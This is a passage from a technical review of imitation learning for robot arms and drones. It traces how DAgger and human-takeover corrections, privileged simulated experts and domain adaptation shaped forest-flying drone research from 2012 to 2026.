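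Zhu and colleagues therefore asked people to rate how late each takeover had been, on a four-point scale from a minor mistake to a crash. The ratings let the computer compare stretches of driving. If a driver who tolerates large errors steps in, the preceding stretch was probably worse than one that a stricter driver let pass. From many such comparisons, the computer learned to estimate how dangerous each action was, and it trained the policy to avoid dangerous actions even where nobody had supplied a label. On a simulated highway, 34% of runs ended in a collision or off the road, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. At an intersection, the rate fell only from 45% to 40%. The highway experiment used more than 2,200 takeovers, far more than a drone team could collect with a pilot in a forest.

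Delay may be normal when people supervise robots. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm in 24 training runs. The robot's actions were about as good when people stepped in as when they did not, but the robot had stopped making progress over the steps before they stepped in. People's corrections were also worse than their demonstrations, which suggests that full control is not enough to produce good labels.

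Teegavarapu and colleagues responded by treating corrections as hints about what to try and letting the robot learn from its own successes and failures which hints to follow. Their method's success rates were 10% to 50% higher than those of competing methods. Applying it to the forest drone would be difficult because the drone would have to hit trees to learn from failure. The drone also flies forward at a fixed speed, so it shows no stalled progress before it crashes.

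Another approach is to warn the person earlier. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a headset display that shows a robot arm's next 1.5 seconds of planned movement in the space around it. The operator can take over before the mistake happens, which addresses both reaction delay and crashes. Success averaged 70.3% over four tasks, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger without the display.

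This gain came from combining the display with additional training. On the smallest datasets, policies trained only to copy the corrections had an average success rate of 40% when the corrections were collected with the display and 37% when they were collected without it. With the display, the average rose to 54% when Jiang and colleagues also trained the policy to prefer each correction to the movement that the operator had rejected. Without the display, the same additional training lowered the average to 31%. The forest controller could not have used such a preview, because it computed one command at a time and had no plan to draw. The white line on the pilot's screen was the nearest equivalent.

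### Adjusting the robot while it keeps moving

Taking over completely can also produce data that do not match the policy's own behaviour. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger*, a March 2026 paper on inserting parts with a robot arm, notes that the switch can abruptly change the robot's situation. In *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, Wang and Kantor (2026) are concerned that long stretches of expert control cover situations further from those the policy reaches. They add synthetic recoveries around the expert's path, spread according to an estimate of the policy's errors. Their experiments used a program as the expert, so the results do not show how well the method works with human corrections.

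Residual correction avoids the switch by keeping the policy running while the person adds an adjustment to its command. In *Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025), the person holds a handle on the robot arm and pushes it towards the right movement. The person feels the result immediately, which provides the feedback the forest pilot lacked. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) also reduces the need for constant attention by alerting the person when the measured contact force differs from the predicted one. A drone has no contact force to measure until it touches a branch.

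Even with feedback, the size of a person's correction may not be worth copying. In *When, Where, and What to Correct*, Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026) let people nudge a robot arm with a handheld controller during three precision tasks. A policy that copied the nudges succeeded in 11 of 36 trials, compared with 12 for the uncorrected robot. The researchers then used the nudges only to learn when the robot needed help and in which directions to adjust its joints. The robot found the size of the adjustment by trial and error, and succeeded in 27 of 36 trials.

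In one comparison, the typical adjustment learned by copying was 3.7 times as large as the one learned by trial and error. The larger adjustments resemble the forest pilot's oversized turns, although Singh and colleagues also designed the trial-and-error training to favour small adjustments. A person can misjudge the size of a correction even when its timing and direction are right.

### Letting later policies supply the labels

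Under human-gated takeover, most of a robot's running time goes unlabelled because nobody intervenes. Li, Della Santina and Kober (2026), in *Old Experience, New Lessons*, use later versions of the policy to label these earlier runs. A later policy has learned from more human corrections, so it may output the action an earlier one should have taken. No person has to label the old recordings, so these labels avoid the problems of missing feedback and reaction delay.

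In a tomato-picking test with 20 trials per method, the robot succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 40% for a method that used only complete sequences of human corrections. Half of that gain came from also using incomplete sequences, which raised success to 60% without any relabelling. Most of the other evidence comes from simulations with a programmed teacher that always gave the best command.

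Labels from a policy can also be wrong, so Li and colleagues accept one only when at least ten later versions of the policy are available and broadly agree. They also let the policy choose any action in a range around the accepted label. Without the agreement check, the success rate on a simulated assembly task fell from 98.9% to 9.5%. The forest team trained only three policies in each location, too few for this check.

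Agreement between policies would not have solved the problem of the hidden branches either. Every version of the forest controller learned from the same pilot, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that later policies can share an error. If the pilot never reacted to a thin branch, every version could fail to avoid it.

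## Later forest-flying drones and what replaced the human pilot

Dey and colleagues, a group that again included Bagnell and Hebert, trained the Carnegie Mellon team's next drone to estimate distances, which a planner used to choose a path. Nobody had to label the drone's flights, because it did not learn steering commands.

### Learning distance instead of commands

The training images came from a small ground rover that carried the same kind of camera as the drone, mounted next to a stereo camera, which measures distance by comparing two views. Dey and colleagues drove the rover by joystick at four sites, in summer and winter, and collected about 16,000 images with measured distances. A learning algorithm then estimated the distance to each small patch of an image. It used the four feature types from the 2012 drone, a standard description of edge directions and the output of a tree detector.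 It also used features from the image column around each patch, because a patch of bark alone gives little indication of its distance.

DAgger played no part in this, and labels from a stereo camera avoided the pilot's problems with the disconnected joystick.

The drone steered by receding-horizon control, which means choosing the best of a fixed set of paths, flying the first part of it and then choosing again. Five times a second, a computer on the ground scored 78 five-metre paths on collision risk and progress towards a goal.

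Overestimating the distance to a tree is worse than underestimating it, because the drone hits the tree instead of swerving unnecessarily. Dey and colleagues therefore measured how far the estimates typically erred in each direction. When the computer estimated 3 metres, for example, the true distance might average 4 metres if the estimate was too short and 2.5 metres if it was too long. The computer built three versions of each scene, one from the original estimates and two from estimates adjusted by the typical errors, and chose the path with the lowest average risk across the three.

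With three versions, the drone avoided 96.6% of trees over 1,020 metres of flight, compared with 92.5% over 1,010 metres with a single version. If a drone passed a tree every five metres, as in the dense forest of 2012, these rates would mean a collision every 147 metres with three versions and every 67 metres with one.

The computer also briefly kept each detected obstacle point on a local map, with a score that decreased over time until the computer deleted the point. A tree that had just left the image therefore still counted against any path that swerved into it. The narrow field of view, which had caused 29.3% of the failures in the park in 2012, became the least common cause. Large trees now caused 39% of failures, and branches and leaves caused 33%. Thin trees and the narrow view together caused the other 28%, so the narrow view caused at most 14%.

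The distances flown are harder to compare with those of 2012. The new drone flew 137 metres without crashing in an area with one tree per 12 by 12 metres, nominally the same density as the earlier park. But the denser test area had one tree per 6 by 6 metres, only a quarter of the density of the 2012 forest, and the aircraft also differed.

### Moving a policy to another drone or forest

The same laboratory later returned to reactive control. In *Learning Transferable Policies for Monocular Reactive MAV Control*, Daftry, Bagnell and Hebert (2016) noted that the 2012 method does not carry over easily to new environments. They wanted to reuse a pilot's recordings on another aircraft, or in another season or forest, without collecting new commands.

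Their method, domain adaptation, needs labelled images from the old setting but only unlabelled images from the new one. A neural network learns to reproduce the labels, and training also penalises any difference between its internal features in the two settings. In simplified form, training minimises

imitation error + λd²

where d is the distance between the average features of the old images and those of the new ones, and λ sets how much that distance counts. The penalty pushes the network towards features that are similar in both settings, such as the shape of a trunk rather than the colour of summer leaves.

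Daftry and colleagues tested three changes: from the AR.Drone to a larger quadrotor with a better camera, from summer to winter, and from a set of forest-trail images made in Zurich to the woods near Carnegie Mellon. The drones flew a total of 6 kilometres at 1.5 metres per second and avoided more than 1,900 trees, with an accuracy above 90%. The policies did better with adaptation than without it.

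In the first two tests, the adapted policies did better in the new setting than in the old one, but the new settings were easier. The larger quadrotor handled wind better, and winter trees had no leaves to hit. The Zurich images produced only a slight improvement, which Daftry and colleagues attributed to the images' coarse labels of left, centre and right.

Daftry and colleagues cite DAgger but describe no rounds of correction in the new settings. Domain adaptation could not replace such rounds. Unlabelled winter images can help a network recognise a trunk in snow, but the network cannot learn from them which command to give when the drone is too close to one.

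### A program as the teacher

Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues (2021), in *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild*, cite both the forest drone paper and the DAgger paper. They kept DAgger but replaced the human pilot with a privileged expert, a program that provides demonstrations in simulation using information the real drone will not have.

The expert has the exact position of every surface in the simulated world and the drone's exact motion. For each situation, it samples 50,000 possible paths for the next second, discards those that hit something and keeps the best three. This is far too slow for real flight, but the simulation can be paused while it runs. The policy receives only what the real drone can measure: a depth image (a picture that records distance at each pixel), its own speed and orientation, and the desired direction. It also outputs three paths, each with an estimated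 risk of collision. A single path would be a poor target because the expert might pass a tree on either side, and the average of the two routes would hit the tree.

The DAgger procedure includes a safeguard:

1. The program plans a collision-free route through a simulated environment.
2. The policy controls the drone as long as it stays within a set distance of that route. Otherwise, a conventional controller steers along the route.
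3. The expert labels the situations that the drone reaches.
4. After every 30 environments, the policy retrains on all the data so far, and the permitted distance grows by 0.25 metres, up to a limit of 6.

The permitted distance starts at zero, so the first flights follow the planned route, just as the first iteration in 2012 used only the pilot's flights. With 850 environments, training took about 28 rounds and 90,000 examples, compared with three iterations for the forest team.

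A program can keep labeling without getting tired, and it has no reaction delay because it computes each label for the exact situation in the simulator. Simulated crashes also do no damage. But the expert may steer around an obstacle hidden from the drone's camera, and the policy cannot learn to react to something missing from its inputs. Loquercio and colleagues kept the expert's paths short partly so that the policy could predict them from its own sensors.

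The other difficulty is transfer from simulation to reality. A simulated forest does not look much like a real one in colour, and a version of the policy trained on colour images did much worse. Simulated and real depth images differ less. Loquercio and colleagues also computed the simulated depth images by matching pairs of stereo images, as real depth cameras do, so the training data had the same sort of gaps and noise.

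They flew the trained policy outdoors with no further training, mostly along 40-metre courses. In forests and snowy mountain terrain, the drone never crashed at 3 or 5 metres per second. It completed 8 of 10 flights at 7 metres per second and 60% of flights at 10 metres per second. If crashes are equally likely at every point along the course, a 60% completion rate over 40 metres means an average of one crash every 78 metres. That is about twice the distance the 2012 drone flew between crashes in the dense forest, at nearly seven times the speed, though the forests were different.

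Onboard computing made such speeds possible. The drone took 42 milliseconds to turn a sensor reading into a plan, and at top speed it flew 42 centimetres in that time. With the Wi-Fi delay that Tran and colleagues measured, it would have flown more than six metres.

Some of the old problems remained. Both failures at 7 metres per second happened because the drone was rotating quickly and obstacles came into view too late. Its camera had a field of view of about 90 degrees, almost the same as the 2012 camera. At 10 metres per second, the expert itself often failed to find a safe path, so better imitation alone would not have been enough. Real air resistance, motor delays and falling battery voltage also differed from those in the simulation.

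### Teachers and training signals in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use privileged experts. In *PILOT*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026) used a planner with full knowledge of the obstacles to teach a policy that receives depth images. The drone then flew indoors and outdoors without retraining.

Other recent work varies the sensor and the source of training. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate Imitation Learning for Event-based Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments*, used an event camera, whose pixels each report changes in brightness as they happen, so fast motion does not blur the image. Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, ran successive rounds of DAgger in simulated forests. Lee, Rathod and colleagues (2025), in *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, used reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial against a score.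 Their Carnegie Mellon team shared no authors with the 2012 group. Feng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Geometry-Aware Planning Representations for Monocular Flight with Cross-Modal Supervision*, returned to a single ordinary camera. Wei, Ragbir and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-based Navigation of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Orchards*, kept the human pilot as the source of training.

| Work | Sensor for obstacles | Teacher | DAgger | Result | Outdoors? |
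|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messikommer and colleagues | Event camera | Program trained by reinforcement learning | Part of the method, and a baseline | 5 of 5 real flights, peak 9.8 m/s | No |
| Lee (Aero-VPA) | Colour and depth camera | Planner with a full map | Method | 21.1% of simulated missions; 52.2% with a safety layer, at 1.2 to 1.4 m/s | No |
| Lee and colleagues | Depth camera | None; a score based partly on a map | Absent | 20 real flights without a collision, up to 4 m/s | Yes |
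| Feng and colleagues | One fisheye camera | Depth-based network, plus a score for each path | Absent | 90% in a simulated forest at 6 m/s; up to 6.5 m/s in a real one | Yes |
| Wei and colleagues | One colour camera | Human pilot who takes over | Method, in its takeover form | Intervention rate below 10% after three iterations, trained at 0.6 m/s | Yes |

The Aero-VPA experiments give reason to doubt that DAgger can repair every cloned policy. Lee first trained a policy on about 5.5 million frames of a privileged expert's flights. Its typical error on recordings it had not seen was only 0.02 metres per second, yet it failed all 60 test missions. The policy was repeating its last command and barely using the camera image, much like the car that learned to keep braking. When Lee replaced the policy's record of its last command with one from another moment, its output typically changed by 0.85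 metres per second, compared with 0.01 when he replaced the image.

One round of DAgger raised the success rate to 21.1%, but a second lowered it to 12.8%, and four versions of a third round scored between 11.1% and 15.6%. Withholding the last command from the policy did not solve the problem, because the policy copied its measured speed instead. Lee trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance in training.

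A hand-written safety layer helped more than further rounds of DAgger. It remembered depth readings for 15 seconds, restricted movement towards remembered obstacles and backed the drone away the way it had come when it got too close. With this layer, crashes after the first DAgger round fell from 72.2% of missions to 22.2%, although the share of missions that ran out of time rose from 2.8% to 23.3%. The memory resembles the one Dey and colleagues used in 2014, but Lee names a different system, NanoMap, as a precedent. Remembering obstacles did not fully make up for the camera's narrow view. In a trial of the first version, 8 of 10 collisions were with obstacles beside or behind the camera.

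DAgger did better in the event-camera work, but only when it started from a cloned policy. In Messikommer and colleagues' tests in ten simulated forests, DAgger alone succeeded three times, cloning alone eight times, and cloning followed by DAgger every time. DAgger alone had the same number of simulated camera readings as cloning, which was too few to learn the task from scratch.

Simulating an event camera is slow, so they also ran DAgger without one. They trained a second policy to imitate the event-camera policy from the drone's exact state and the distances to obstacles. This second policy flew in the simulator in place of the first, and the teacher's corrections trained the part of the network that the two policies shared. This method also succeeded in all ten forests and cut the last stage of training from 52.44 hours to 1.86. Preparing the data and pretraining the network took nearly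 200 hours more, though later policies can reuse much of that work. The real flights took place indoors among at most ten obstacles, and an external tracking system supplied the drone's position and motion. In simulation without that information, the success rate halved.

The reinforcement learning system at Carnegie Mellon trains its policy using a score for clearance, smoothness and speed instead of a teacher's commands. Its simulator calculates how a small change in each command would alter the score, and training adjusts the policy accordingly. The score also rewards following the quickest route to the goal, which helps the policy learn to get around large obstacles. That route comes from a map of travel times that the policy never receives. Because the policy trains on its own flights, it encounters the consequences of its mistakes without DAgger. The policy reached the goal in 86% of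 simulated trials but still had trouble backtracking in a maze-like mine.

Only five of its 20 outdoor flights were in a forest, and they covered 281 metres in total without a collision. A drone that crashed every 200 metres on average would still have about a one-in-four chance of doing the same, so the result is encouraging but does not establish a low crash rate.

Feng and colleagues use a single forward camera, the sensor most like the one used in 2012, but with a 160-degree view. Their planner compares two successive images and uses the distance the drone moved between them to judge scale. In training, one network first learns to plan from depth images, and a second learns to reproduce the first one's internal features from camera images. The planner then learns to use the camera features, guided by a score for each path. In 40 simulated forest flights at 6 metres per second, the full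 method succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a simpler planner that used one image and learned from the score alone, and 100% for a planner given true depth. Feng and colleagues also flew a drone along a route of about 40 metres through a real dense forest but did not report a success rate there.

Neither of these systems appears to build directly on the 2012 drone. Both papers cite Loquercio and colleagues, but neither cites the forest flights or DAgger.

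The orchard drone is much more clearly connected to the forest flights, which Wei and colleagues cite. They chose human teaching partly because good simulators for agriculture are scarce. They used human-gated takeover, but giving the pilot full control produced inconsistent training data, since he could fly above the trees or slow almost to a stop. They therefore fixed the height and forward speed, as the forest team had done, and let the pilot correct only the turning. He supplied 5,193 corrective examples in the first round after the initial demonstrations, then 2,507 and 630 in the next two. His demonstrations and corrections totaled about 35 minutes of flight.

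Wei and colleagues also rebuilt the 2012 controller and trained it in the same way. After one iteration, it needed slightly less help than their neural network, though the difference could be due to chance. After three, the neural network needed significantly less help, and it flew further between interventions in rows of trees new to both. The rebuilt controller differed from the original in using smaller images and commanding turns, so the test compares the two designs in an orchard and does not repeat the forest flights.
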